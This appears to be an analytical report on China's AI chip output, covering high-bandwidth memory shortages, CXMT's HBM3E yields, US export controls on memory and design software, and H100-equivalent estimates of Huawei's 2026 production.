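Chinese factories can make more logic dies than Huawei has memory for. Three foreign companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is hard to make because a fault in one layer can ruin a whole stack. China acquired about 13 million stacks before a US rule cut off sales in December 2024, and that stock should run out in 2026. The Chinese company CXMT is starting to produce a recent generation of HBM, but only 20% to 30% of that output works. Huawei has designed one of its chips to work without HBM. Prices of Chinese AI chips have risen sharply.

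### How manufacturers build a stack

An HBM stack begins as several wafers of DRAM. Turning them into a stack takes five main steps:

1. Etching machines cut thousands of deep, narrow holes into each die. Other machines line the holes and fill them with copper. These vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, carry signals and power between the layers.
2. Workers glue each wafer to a stiff carrier and grind down its back until it is about 50 micrometres thick, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper. This exposes the lower ends of the copper.
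3. Cutting machines separate the wafer into dies, and the manufacturer discards those that fail its tests.
4. A bonding machine places eight, 12 or more dies on top of a base die, which handles communication with the processor. Heat and pressure join each layer to the next through tiny bumps of solder.
5. The manufacturer tests the finished stack, which then goes to a packaging line.

Thin silicon cracks and warps easily, and a single bad connection can disable a layer. Testing the dies first removes many of the faulty ones, but some faults appear only after bonding, when it is too late to swap a die. If each layer has the same chance of success and one failure ruins the stack, then

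stack yield = (success rate per layer)^(number of layers)

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 82% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 36% |
| 85% | 27% | 14% | 4% |

A company that gets each layer right 95% of the time therefore loses a third of its eight-layer stacks. The formula somewhat overstates the losses, because manufacturers build in spare connections. But errors still compound across layers, so a memory company can be nearly as good as its rivals at each step and still produce far fewer working stacks. Taller stacks are harder for a newcomer for the same reason, and Nvidia's suppliers already have 20-layer stacks on their roadmaps.

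### Why AI chips need so much bandwidth

The bandwidth of a memory device is the number of data connections multiplied by the speed of each one. HBM3E, the generation CXMT is now trying to make, has 1,024 connections per stack, each carrying up to 9.6 billion bits a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes:

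1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8 = about 1,230 gigabytes a second

A typical module of server memory has 64 data connections running at 6.4 billion bits a second, which gives 51 gigabytes a second. An HBM stack has 16 times as many connections, each one and a half times as fast. So many wires can fit between memory and processor only because the stack sits right beside the logic die.

When a model generates a reply, the chip has to read the model's parameters, also called weights, again for every token. For the 100-gigabyte model in the earlier example, the server module would need about two seconds to deliver them once, which limits the chip to one token every two seconds. Eight HBM3E stacks working in parallel would need about a hundredth of a second, which raises the limit to nearly 100 tokens a second. Matching the eight stacks would take about 190 ordinary modules.

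A chip running a mixture-of-experts model reads less of the model from memory for each token. But the saving shrinks when the chip serves many users at once, because their tokens use different experts and the chip must still read most of the model.

### The stock from before December 2024

The US Bureau of Industry and Security announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Sellers now need a licence to send HBM to China, and the foreign direct product rules extend this requirement to HBM made in South Korea.

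The rule requires a licence for memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the stack's area. That includes HBM2E, a generation older than HBM3. The eight HBM2E stacks in Huawei's Ascend 910C together move 3.2 terabytes a second, or 400 gigabytes a second each. A stack covers roughly 110 square millimetres, so each moves about 3.6 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Patel and colleagues put the threshold higher, describing the rule as covering anything more advanced than HBM2E.

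That helps to explain why China rushed to buy high-bandwidth memory before the export controls took effect. Press reports had signalled the controls for months, and Samsung had memory to sell because it had failed to win much business from Western designers of AI chips. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung alone supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, shipping 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million.

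A 910C uses eight stacks, so the simplest sum is

13 million ÷ 8 = about 1.6 million chips

Huawei could not make that many, because it did not get all the memory, lost some in packaging and used some in an earlier chip, the 910B, which takes four stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and that 80% of packages worked.

| | Stacks (millions) |
|---|---|
| Chinese purchases | 13.0 |
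| Huawei's share | 10.4 |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs | 1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs | 6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The 2.8 million stacks in the last row would make about 280,000 more 910Cs. If Huawei had received 90% of the original purchases instead of 80%, it would have had 1.3 million more stacks, which would raise the remainder by nearly half. The estimate of the remainder is therefore much less certain than the estimate of the original stock.

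Forecasts of when China's stock of foreign HBM would run out have already slipped once. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run short by the end of that year. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up the last of it during 2026. The stockpiled memory is also of little use for Huawei's newer chips. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes, but the Ascend 950DT has room for only four stacks and needs at least 24 gigabytes and much more bandwidth from each.

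Some foreign memory still reaches China without a licence, though nobody outside the trade knows how much. Epoch AI's median estimate is enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs in 2026, but it calls these figures highly speculative. If they are roughly right, about one in 20 of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 use this memory. Prices also suggest a shortage. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) quotes people who say unofficial HBM typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay.

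### How far CXMT has come

CXMT is a serious competitor in ordinary DRAM. It had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest supplier. China Daily's *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026) reported in September that CXMT had supplied the memory for a flagship smartphone that was among the first to use LPDDR6, the newest memory for mobile devices. The company has hired engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and a state fund has invested $2 billion in it.

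HBM is another matter. The three foreign suppliers took practically all the world's HBM revenue in the same quarter, with SK Hynix at 50%, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. This was risk production, a trial run that a chipmaker starts before it finishes qualifying a product for sale. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, were testing the memory with their processors and could use it in commercial products in 2027.

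By late October, CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). They put its yield at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. One said that in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. CXMT did not comment.

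The yield gap may come from fairly small differences at each step. If both companies' figures refer to finished eight-layer stacks and every loss comes from the layers, SK Hynix gets each layer right about 96% of the time and CXMT 82% to 86%. Raising CXMT's rate to 95% would bring its yield to 66%. The company has sent customers a second version of its HBM3E with changes meant to improve yields, and its engineers will learn where faults arise by running a production line.

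Until then, the memory will be expensive. At a 25% yield, CXMT has to pay for four stacks to get one that works, while SK Hynix pays for about 1.4. If both companies spent the same on each stack, a working one would cost CXMT 2.8 times as much. One of Reuters' sources expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign products.

CXMT also gives up ordinary DRAM sales in a very strong market when it puts wafers into HBM at a 25% yield. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan, about seven times the figure a year earlier. The company's president credited larger capacity and higher DRAM prices. So CXMT's decision to make HBM looks more like a response to its customers' shortage, and perhaps to the government's wishes, than a way to earn more this year. However, its profits from DRAM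 can pay for new HBM lines.

### Memory takes more wafers than logic

Low yields matter more because an AI chip contains so many memory dies. Suppose, for illustration, that a wafer holds 500 DRAM dies, enough for about 62 eight-layer stacks. At a 25% yield, only 15 or 16 of those stacks work, so a 950DT with four stacks uses about a quarter of a memory wafer. By the previous estimate, one SMIC logic wafer supplies 25 chips of the 950 series, and CXMT would have to process between six and seven memory wafers to match it. At SK Hynix's yield, it would need only two or three.

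CXMT is expanding quickly from a very low base. Epoch AI uses these estimates from SemiAnalysis, which it treats as rates reached at the end of each year:

| Year | CXMT wafers for HBM per month | Share of its DRAM wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | – |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% |

The sixfold increase in 2026 will not show up in that year's chips. Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished AI chip, so wafers started after July become finished chips in 2027. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, less than a third of what Samsung sent China in December 2024 alone.

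Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030 and to use more than 30% of it for HBM. Those two changes would raise its HBM capacity roughly tenfold from the end of 2026. The forecast depends on CXMT choosing to make HBM instead of other memory, and that choice could change with prices.

XMC is China's second source of HBM, but there is little reliable information about its output. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that all of it goes to Huawei. Two other Chinese memory makers, JHICC and Swaysure, could have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030.

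### The foreign machines that expansion needs

A factory that makes ordinary DRAM can't switch to HBM without extra equipment for the copper connections, the thinning and the stacking. CXMT had not installed enough of it by September 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. The machines for etching holes, filling them with copper and thinning wafers are the same kinds that Huawei needs for stacking logic, and the same uneven export controls apply to them. The controls also differ among the remaining steps:

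- **Cutting wafers into dies.** DISCO and Panasonic of Japan are among the suppliers, and their machines face no controls.
- **Bonding the layers.** Controls cover the advanced bonders that the South Korean company Hanmi makes for HBM3.
- **Inspection.** KLA, Onto Innovation and Camtek can sell China the tools that check alignment and find defects in the bonds.

Patel and colleagues think the restriction on Hanmi's bonders does little harm, because CXMT can run older machines more slowly without adding much to its costs. CXMT also bought several years' worth of equipment in 2024, when it expected an Entity List designation that did not come that year.

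Controls on CXMT alone would leave another gap, because CXMT could make the DRAM wafers and send them to other Chinese companies for the remaining steps. The big foreign memory companies do their own stacking, but in China the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to add the copper connections and assemble the stacks. Patel and colleagues therefore argue for countrywide controls on the equipment.

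In addition to the problem with stacking machines, US controls restrict CXMT's access to some of the most advanced equipment for making DRAM dies. Weaker dies produce weaker HBM even when stacked perfectly, which may partly explain why CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to HBM3 in tests.

### How Huawei designs around the shortage

Huawei announced in September 2025 that the Ascend 950 series would use its own memory, HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. It describes both as HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* (2025) noted that the company had not disclosed how it would make this memory or what packaging it would use. The Huawei branding therefore does not show that Huawei, or any other Chinese company, made the DRAM.

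In the 950PR, the memory is probably not HBM in the usual sense. Epoch AI gives three reasons for thinking that it is closer to LPDDR:

- The 950PR has the same 128 gigabytes of memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth.
- A photograph said to show the chip has large modules that seem to be memory, but they sit too far from the logic dies for HBM.
- Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR and hardly any HBM.

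The photograph may not be genuine, and CXMT could have designed a special memory for Huawei that fits neither category. But the timing is hard to explain if the chip uses ordinary HBM. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 units of the 950PR in 2026, half of its expected Ascend total, and no known Chinese source could have supplied that much HBM.

Patel and colleagues dismissed this option in 2025, arguing that LPDDR was too slow for the leading language models or for serving large numbers of users. That is a good objection to a chip that has to do everything, but Huawei avoided much of the problem by using the 950PR mainly to process prompts. Because the 950PR and 950DT share a logic die, Huawei can also shift production from one to the other as memory arrives.

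Huawei lists two versions of the 950DT, with 144 and 96 gigabytes of memory, both with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. Epoch AI concludes that the larger version has four 12-layer memory stacks and the smaller has four eight-layer ones. It assumes that Huawei is shipping the smaller version in 2026 because CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce eight-layer stacks. That version has a third less memory, so a model with 100 gigabytes of weights would no longer fit on one chip.

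Domestic memory may also be too slow for the 950DT's specification, which requires each of the four stacks to supply 1 terabyte a second. The HBM3 standard allows 819 gigabytes a second per stack, so four stacks at that speed would supply about 3.3 terabytes a second, 18% less than Huawei advertises. CXMT's memory might be fast enough even if it falls short of SK Hynix's HBM3E, since Reuters' source said only that its performance was closer to HBM3. Tests of finished 950DTs should show whether it is fast enough.

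Huawei might use slower memory again. Epoch AI found no sign of this in the specifications Huawei had published for chips through 2029. But the 960PR, which Huawei added in September 2026, has only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, so the company appears to be keeping the option open. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is reducing the memory in a future flagship, the Rubin Ultra. Early reports put its memory at 1 terabyte, while more recent ones mention configurations as small as 192 gigabytes.

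### Higher prices and slower sales

In September 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese designers had raised their prices sharply, and its sources blamed the cost of HBM.

| Product | Earlier price (yuan) | September 2026 price (yuan) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Not given | more than 250,000 | 20% to 50% in two months |
| Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 in January | more than 80,000 | about 30% |
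| Ascend 910C | about 90,000 in January | more than 110,000 | more than 20% |
| Cambricon 690 | Not given | Not given | 20% to 30% in two months |

MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases. None of the four companies responded to Reuters. According to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026), Cambricon later told a Chinese newspaper that it had not published any information about price rises and could not predict future prices, but it did not explicitly deny raising prices.

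The 250,000 yuan that Reuters reported for the 950DT was about $37,000 at the September exchange rate, close to the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumed for Nvidia's much faster B300. The 950DT's price advantage has almost disappeared, though the comparison is inexact because Reuters' figure is for a complete card and quotes vary by contract.

Memory costs explain only part of the price gap between Huawei's 950DT and 950PR. The two chips have the same logic dies, yet the 950DT costs about 170,000 yuan ($25,000) more. Epoch AI uses a deliberately low price of $15 a gigabyte for HBM, which makes the 950DT's 144 gigabytes worth about $2,200. Even at five times that price, the memory would cost only $11,000. More difficult packaging accounts for some of the rest, but Huawei is probably also charging what buyers will pay for a chip in short supply.

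The 950PR became more expensive even though it probably contains no HBM, because other kinds of memory are also scarce. China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026) reported that memory costs had risen five- to sevenfold since early 2025, as manufacturers shifted production towards servers. Switching to LPDDR lets Huawei avoid the HBM shortage, but not the wider memory shortage. Micron's chief executive said in June that he expected memory to stay scarce beyond 2027, because new factories take years to build.

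The shortage seems to have limited the growth of Cambricon, a smaller designer, without reducing its sales. The brokerage Guohai Securities says Cambricon's 690 chip uses HBM3, which would put the company in competition with Huawei for the scarcest kind of memory. Cambricon's revenue grew by about 160% from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026, but by only 76% in the second. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (2026) attributes the slowdown to supply constraints and stronger domestic competition. Growth recovered to 104% in the third quarter, when revenue reached a record 3.53 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). That was still less than analysts had expected, and *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) links the miss to a tighter supply of chips.

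Cambricon's accounts show heavy stockpiling. 可杨 (2026) reports in *明年芯片出货超100万颗？* that its inventory rose from 4.9 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.7 billion at the end of September, and its advance payments to suppliers from 0.7 billion to 3 billion. The company also wrote off 502 million yuan in the first nine months, mainly because raw materials it had bought as a strategic reserve were getting old. It does not say how much of the inventory is memory. Cambricon may be accumulating other parts while it waits for one it is short of, or buying whatever it can find because it fears being cut off. Either would leave it with large stocks and too few chips to sell.

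Smaller suppliers have had to choose between customers. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its planned 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips, according to one of Reuters' sources, and diverted some it had meant to use itself.

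## How far does Chinese chip design depend on foreign software?

Losing design software hurts a chipmaker more slowly than losing memory, because engineers use most of it before production begins. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens hold more than 80% of the Chinese market, and Chinese design tools mostly support processes of 14 nm and older. But Huawei has kept designing new chips since it lost its American software suppliers in 2019, so the dependence does little to limit China's output of AI chips in 2026. It matters more for smaller designers, and for future chips with stacked logic or new kinds of transistor.

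### From code to layout

Designing a logic die takes five main steps, each with its own programs:

1. Engineers describe the circuit in code that sets out what it should do in each clock cycle. They run the code in a simulator, and often on special hardware that imitates the chip, to find mistakes.
2. A synthesis program turns the code into logic gates, small circuits that each perform one simple operation. It picks them from a library of standard cells.
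3. A placement and routing program arranges the cells on the die and draws the wires between them.
4. Other programs calculate the electrical resistance and capacitance of the wires. From these they work out whether signals arrive on time and whether every part of the die gets enough power.
5. Verification programs check that the layout matches the intended circuit and obeys the foundry's rules, such as the minimum gap between two wires.

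Engineers repeat these steps many times, because solving one problem often causes another. Timing is a good example. A signal has to travel from one storage cell to the next within a clock cycle, and the time left over is called slack:

slack = clock period − (gate delay + wire delay)

At 2 gigahertz, the clock period is 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Suppose the gates on one path take 300 picoseconds and the wires take 150, which leaves 50 picoseconds of slack. If the program moves two gates apart to make room for something else, the wires might take 230 picoseconds. The slack is then −30, and the chip can't run faster than about 1.9 gigahertz. The program has to find a better arrangement without making other paths too slow.

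Good design software can get a faster or smaller chip out of the same factory. Liu Weiping, chairman of Empyrean, China's largest design software company, says some customers spent two or three months trying to meet their targets for speed, power and area by hand. He says an Empyrean program does the job in one or two weeks (证券日报, *从单点突破走向国产EDA全流程*, 2026).

### Why the software is tied to the foundry

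All of these programs need data from the foundry, which supplies a process design kit, a set of files describing how its transistors behave, which layouts it can print and which standard cells are available. The foundry prepares and tests the kit with particular programs. TSMC's 5 nm kit works only with tools from Synopsys and Cadence, according to the Chinese investment note *EDA* (2025).

A chip design program that no foundry has tested is risky to use, even if it is well written, because it may misjudge wire delays and the designer may not find out until the finished wafers come back months later. New software companies need foundries to test their programs, but *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起* (吴 and 胡, 2025) reports that foundries and chip designers have little time for small suppliers. Synopsys and Cadence work with the leading foundries on each new process, so their programs are ready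 when customers start designing for it.

Chinese foundries help domestic software companies enter the market. A broker's note summarised in 中财网's *华大九天AI+3DIC双轮驱动 国产EDA龙头加速突围* (2026) estimates that design kits for Empyrean's tools cover more than 70% of Chinese foundries' process nodes. Most of those nodes are old, so the figure does not show whether Empyrean's tools are ready for SMIC's N+3, the process used for the Ascend 950.

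### Who sells design software in China

吴 and 胡, analysts at the brokerage Galaxy Securities, give these market shares:

| Supplier | Share of the Chinese market, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Synopsys (US) | 32.0% |
| Cadence (US) | 29.1% |
| Siemens (Germany) | 16.6% |
| Empyrean (China) | 5.9% |
| Ansys (US) | 4.8% |
| Keysight (US) | 3.3% |
| Others | 8.3% |

Synopsys has since bought Ansys, which brings the three leaders' combined share to 82.5%. TrendForce's *China's EDA Self-Sufficiency Tops 10% in 2024* (2025) puts the Chinese suppliers' share at just over 10%, which fits the table if they account for about half of the "others". *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the three leaders' worldwide share at more than 85%.

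China once had a stronger position in chip design software. Western governments embargoed such software during the Cold War, and in 1993 a Chinese state project completed its own system, Panda, with 28 tools. After the embargo ended in 1994, Cadence and Synopsys entered the market with low prices and free copies, and Chinese development stalled for about 15 years, according to 吴 and 胡. Empyrean grew out of the remaining Panda team in 2009. It began with tools for analogue circuits and then adapted them for display panels, where it now has over 90% of the Chinese market.

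Empyrean is still much smaller than its foreign rivals. Its audited revenue for 2025 was 1.325 billion yuan, while Synopsys took in $7.05 billion in its 2025 financial year. Empyrean spent 411 million yuan, or 73% of its revenue, on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to 证券时报's *EDA龙头业绩出炉* (2026). That is roughly a twentieth of what Synopsys spends in six months, although the Synopsys figure also covers other products. China has more than 100 design software companies, which Liu considers far too many for the market.

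### What Chinese programs can do

In a paper cited by Wu and Hu, Liu and colleagues estimate how many of the necessary types of design tool have a mature Chinese version.

| Kind of software | Types of tool with a mature Chinese version | Processes supported |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue, memory, radio and display circuits | 100% | Generally 14 nm, some tools 7 or 5 nm |
| Digital circuits | 80% | Generally 14 nm, some tools 7 nm |
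| Chip manufacturing | 70% | Not given |
| Packaging | 60% | Not given |

Liu runs a company that sells these tools, so the percentages are probably on the high side. The row for digital circuits matters most for AI chips. Even at 80% coverage, designers still depend on foreign suppliers, because they can't skip the steps that lack a good domestic tool. Chinese tools also come from many companies and use different data formats, which makes it hard to move a design from one tool to the next.

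Chinese companies sell software for most of the five steps. UniVista, whose leaders came from Synopsys and Cadence, offers simulation, debugging and synthesis tools, according to a company announcement carried by 环球网 (2026). It began preparing for a stock market listing in December 2025, as TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025) reported.

Empyrean is buying companies to fill gaps in its own range, which Li (2026), in *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*, lists as verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation. It plans to pay about 219 million yuan for control of Easy-Logic, which makes software that simplifies digital circuits, according to Li (2026) in *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps*. In November 2026 it also backed the merger of two verification companies into HyperS2C, which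 raised 500 million yuan. But TrendForce notes that Empyrean dropped its planned purchase of Xpeedic, which makes software for simulating whole systems, when the two sides could not agree on terms.

AI may help Chinese companies catch up, though Synopsys and Cadence are also adding it to their products. *AI算力需求爆发催生EDA产业整合潮再起* (王, 2026) reports that AI agents made design revisions about five times faster and cut manual work by about 90% in a demonstration by Lenovo and Xpeedic. In the same article, Liu warned that some of the excitement is hype.

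### American restrictions on design software

The first restrictions applied to particular companies. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American suppliers could no longer sell it design software without a licence.

In August 2022 the United States began to control exports of software for designing gate-all-around transistors. Their gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel, and this reduces leakage when the transistor is very small. Samsung introduced them at 3 nm and TSMC at 2 nm. SMIC still makes transistors from fins, so the rule has little effect on chips that Chinese factories can produce today. It mainly affects Chinese companies that want to design gate-all-around chips and have them made abroad. According to TrendForce, Chinese design tools are especially weak in this area.

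In October 2022 a broader rule required suppliers to get a licence for any controlled item if they knew a Chinese customer was developing or making advanced chips. A rule in December 2024 specifically covered software for designing those chips. It also put licence keys under the same controls as the programs they unlock, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by renewing the licence on an old copy. That month the United States added Empyrean to the Entity List, which could cut it off from American technology.

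Most Chinese designers could still buy software for less advanced chips until late May 2025, when the US Commerce Department wrote to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, requiring licences to supply common types of design software to any customer in China. It withdrew the requirement at the start of July as part of a deal over rare earth magnets, but the earlier controls stayed in force. In October 2025 President Donald Trump threatened to restrict exports of all critical software, but did not do so.

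### What happened during the cut-off

Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services and to accept no new orders. Engineers could keep using installed programs as long as their licence keys were valid, but could not count on updates or technical help. A team halfway through a design for an established process could carry on, while one that needed a bug fix or an update to match a new design kit might have to wait. Siemens restored full access to its software and technical support in July.

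The 2025 cut-off lasted about five weeks, which was too short to show what happens when licence keys expire. If licences last three years and renewals are spread evenly, only about 3% would expire in five weeks, compared with a third in a year. A long cut-off would therefore do far more damage than the events of 2025 suggest, unless companies found a way to run the programs without valid keys.

The Wire China reported that the ban helped Chinese developers. It gave customers a reason to try domestic tools, but the effect on sales is hard to find. Empyrean's revenue grew by 8.4% in 2025, below the roughly 20% forecast earlier for the whole Chinese market. In the first half of 2026 its revenue grew by 13%, and the company made a loss. Customers may be testing domestic tools for a long time before paying for them, or they may have gone back to their usual suppliers once sales resumed. A broker's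 note summarised in 中财网's *华大九天三重驱动突破成长瓶颈 EDA国产替代加速* (2026) predicts annual growth of more than 40% from 2026, which would require much faster growth in the second half of the year.

### How Huawei designs chips without American suppliers

Huawei has had to work without new American software for much longer. In March 2023 Eric Xu said that Huawei and its Chinese partners had largely replaced foreign design tools for processes of 14 nm and older. Since then the company has released phone processors and AI chips made on SMIC's 7 nm-class processes. It has not said which programs it used. It may have combined its own tools and other Chinese ones with foreign programs it installed before 2019, in which case its success is weaker evidence of the quality of Chinese software.

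Qiyunfang, a subsidiary of the equipment maker SiCarrier, also has links to Huawei. In October 2025 it launched two design programs of its own. They are for drawing circuit diagrams and laying out circuit boards, so they can't replace the tools for designing chips.

Huawei has connected tools from several Chinese companies into one working chain and tested it on a real chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (November 2026). One of the suppliers, Phlexing, provides a program that calculates the resistance and capacitance of wires and another that checks the power supply across the die. Its chairman, He Qing, called the project the industry's first successful integration of a domestic tool chain.

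This addresses the problem of incompatible formats, which Huawei is well placed to solve because it can bring designers, foundries and packaging companies together. But the report does not identify the chip or its process node, or compare the result with one from foreign tools. A tool chain that works for a 28 nm controller may fail on an AI processor with tens of billions of transistors.

### Licensed circuit blocks and processor architectures

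Chip designers also license ready-made, tested circuit blocks, called IP cores, such as a processor core or the interface that connects a chip to its memory. Some suppliers deliver these blocks as code, which designers can adapt to different manufacturing processes, while others deliver a finished layout that fits only one. 赛迪研究院's *EDA/IP行业研究报告* (2026) explains that the trade in IP cores grew because designing every block from scratch became too slow and expensive.

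Synopsys and Cadence sell circuit blocks as well as software, and a customer who chooses a supplier's blocks often has to use its tools too. An AI chip needs very fast interfaces to its memory and to other chips, which are among the hardest blocks to design. A company that moves from TSMC to SMIC can't reuse a finished TSMC layout. It needs a new version for SMIC's process, which American suppliers may not be allowed to provide. Chinese companies are trying to supply these blocks instead. UniVista sells high-speed interfaces, and the software company Primarius has moved to buy a supplier of analogue, memory and interface blocks.

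Some Chinese processors also rely on foreign architectures. An architecture defines the instructions that a processor understands, and software written for one does not run directly on another. The British company Arm licenses the architecture used in nearly all phones and in Huawei's server processors. In 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its most powerful server designs to Alibaba because it did not expect to get export licences. Chinese companies can turn to RISC-V, an open architecture with no licence fee, but they still have to design the processor and persuade programmers to support it.

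AI chips depend on Arm less than phones do. Huawei designed the computing cores in its Ascend chips itself, and their most important software is CANN. Losing access to new Arm designs would affect the ordinary processors that run alongside the AI chips in a server.

### Why stacked chips need new software

Huawei plans to stack logic dies in its AI chips, an approach called LogicFolding, which design software made for flat chips can't handle well. Software for stacked chips has to decide which parts of a circuit go on each die, then lay out both dies at the same time, because the connections between them must line up. If it laid out the first die alone, it might leave no suitable places for the second die's connections.

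Timing is also harder to check when dies are stacked. Transistors come out slightly faster on some wafers than on others, so engineers check a design at several speeds. If they use three speeds (slow, typical and fast), a flat chip needs three checks, but a signal that crosses between two dies from different wafers needs nine, because a slow die may be bonded to a fast one. Heat adds further cases, since each die warms the other and temperature changes how fast signals travel. Correcting a mistake found late in the design of a complex system can cost tens of millions of yuan, according to an executive quoted by 王.

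Chinese developers have responded quickly to Huawei's plan. Researchers at Peking University showed a prototype 3D design tool the day after Huawei presented its approach in May 2026, and Empyrean followed with Argus, a verification platform for stacked chips (Cao, 2026, *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*). According to the broker's note from October, Huawei's chip unit, HiSilicon, already uses Empyrean's stacking tools, which complete verification in one or two days.

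Chen Wen of the China Semiconductor Industry Association argues that domestic companies have a real chance in such new fields, where they do not have to reproduce decades of foreign work. The argument has some merit, and Huawei is an unusually committed customer. But Synopsys paid $35 billion for Ansys largely to add simulation of heat, power and mechanical stress, and its customers outside China already sell stacked chips. The analysts in Cao's article expect progress to be difficult for the Chinese companies.

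### Does software limit production now?

Once a design is finished and the foundry has the masks, it can keep making the chip without a new licence for design software. Four more working memory stacks would help Huawei make another Ascend 950DT in 2026, but more software would not. Foundries use specialised software to correct mask patterns for the way light blurs them, and Siemens is strong in this field. But they mainly need this software when preparing masks for a new or revised chip.

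The smaller designers are more exposed than Huawei. Many still rely on current foreign licences, and they lack Huawei's engineers and its influence over Chinese suppliers. If a new cut-off lasted for years, their existing chips would stay in production, but their next ones would fall behind schedule. Output would suffer perhaps two or three years later, when those new chips should have gone on sale.

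Design software will also matter more to Huawei as memory becomes less scarce. Epoch AI expects the weaker performance of each chip to account for more of Huawei's disadvantage by 2028, and Huawei's long-term plan for improving performance is to stack logic. Its first stacked AI chip is due in 2030. If the design takes two to three years, Huawei's engineers will need reliable software for it by 2027 or 2028.

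## How much computing power does Chinese production add up to?

Huawei is on course to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which together could do as much arithmetic per second as about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Smaller Chinese designers may bring the national total to the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, while Nvidia's output is equivalent to about 23 million. More than 40% of Huawei's total depends on foreign memory, which is running out. Using only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei would produce about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1% in 2028. Chinese companies still get more computing power from American chips, which they import, smuggle or rent abroad, than from Chinese ones.

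### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be useful. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, which compare each chip with Nvidia's leading chip of 2022:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak rate of the chip ÷ peak rate of an H100)

Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents by comparing their FP8 rates. An H100 does 1.979 PFLOPS at FP8 and an Ascend 950 does 1, so the 950 counts as about 0.5 of an H100. The 910C has no FP8 mode, so Epoch AI compares FP16 rates instead, about 0.8 PFLOPS against the H100's 0.989, and the 910C counts as about 0.8. The older Huawei chip therefore counts for more than the newer one. On a model that uses FP8, the order would be reversed, because the 910C would have to run at its 16-bit rate and would equal only about 0.4 of an H100.

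The unit does not measure memory. Both versions of the 950 count as 0.5, although the 950DT moves 2.5 times as much data per second as the 950PR. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay within American limits, is an extreme case. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic rate but very fast memory, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that it may be better than an H100 at running models. Chinese companies bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

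The measure also leaves out networking and software, so it doesn't reflect Huawei's ability to link thousands of chips into one system or the software problems that leave those chips idle. Epoch AI thinks the measure overstates Huawei's computing power overall, because Huawei's software is so far behind Nvidia's. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index for running models that adds memory and the links between chips. According to its *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

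### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI built its estimate from the memory available for each chip. The H100-equivalents in the table follow from the conversion rates above.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents | Where the number of units comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably LPDDR | 750,000 | 380,000 | Press report of Huawei's plan |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 | Model of the remaining stock |
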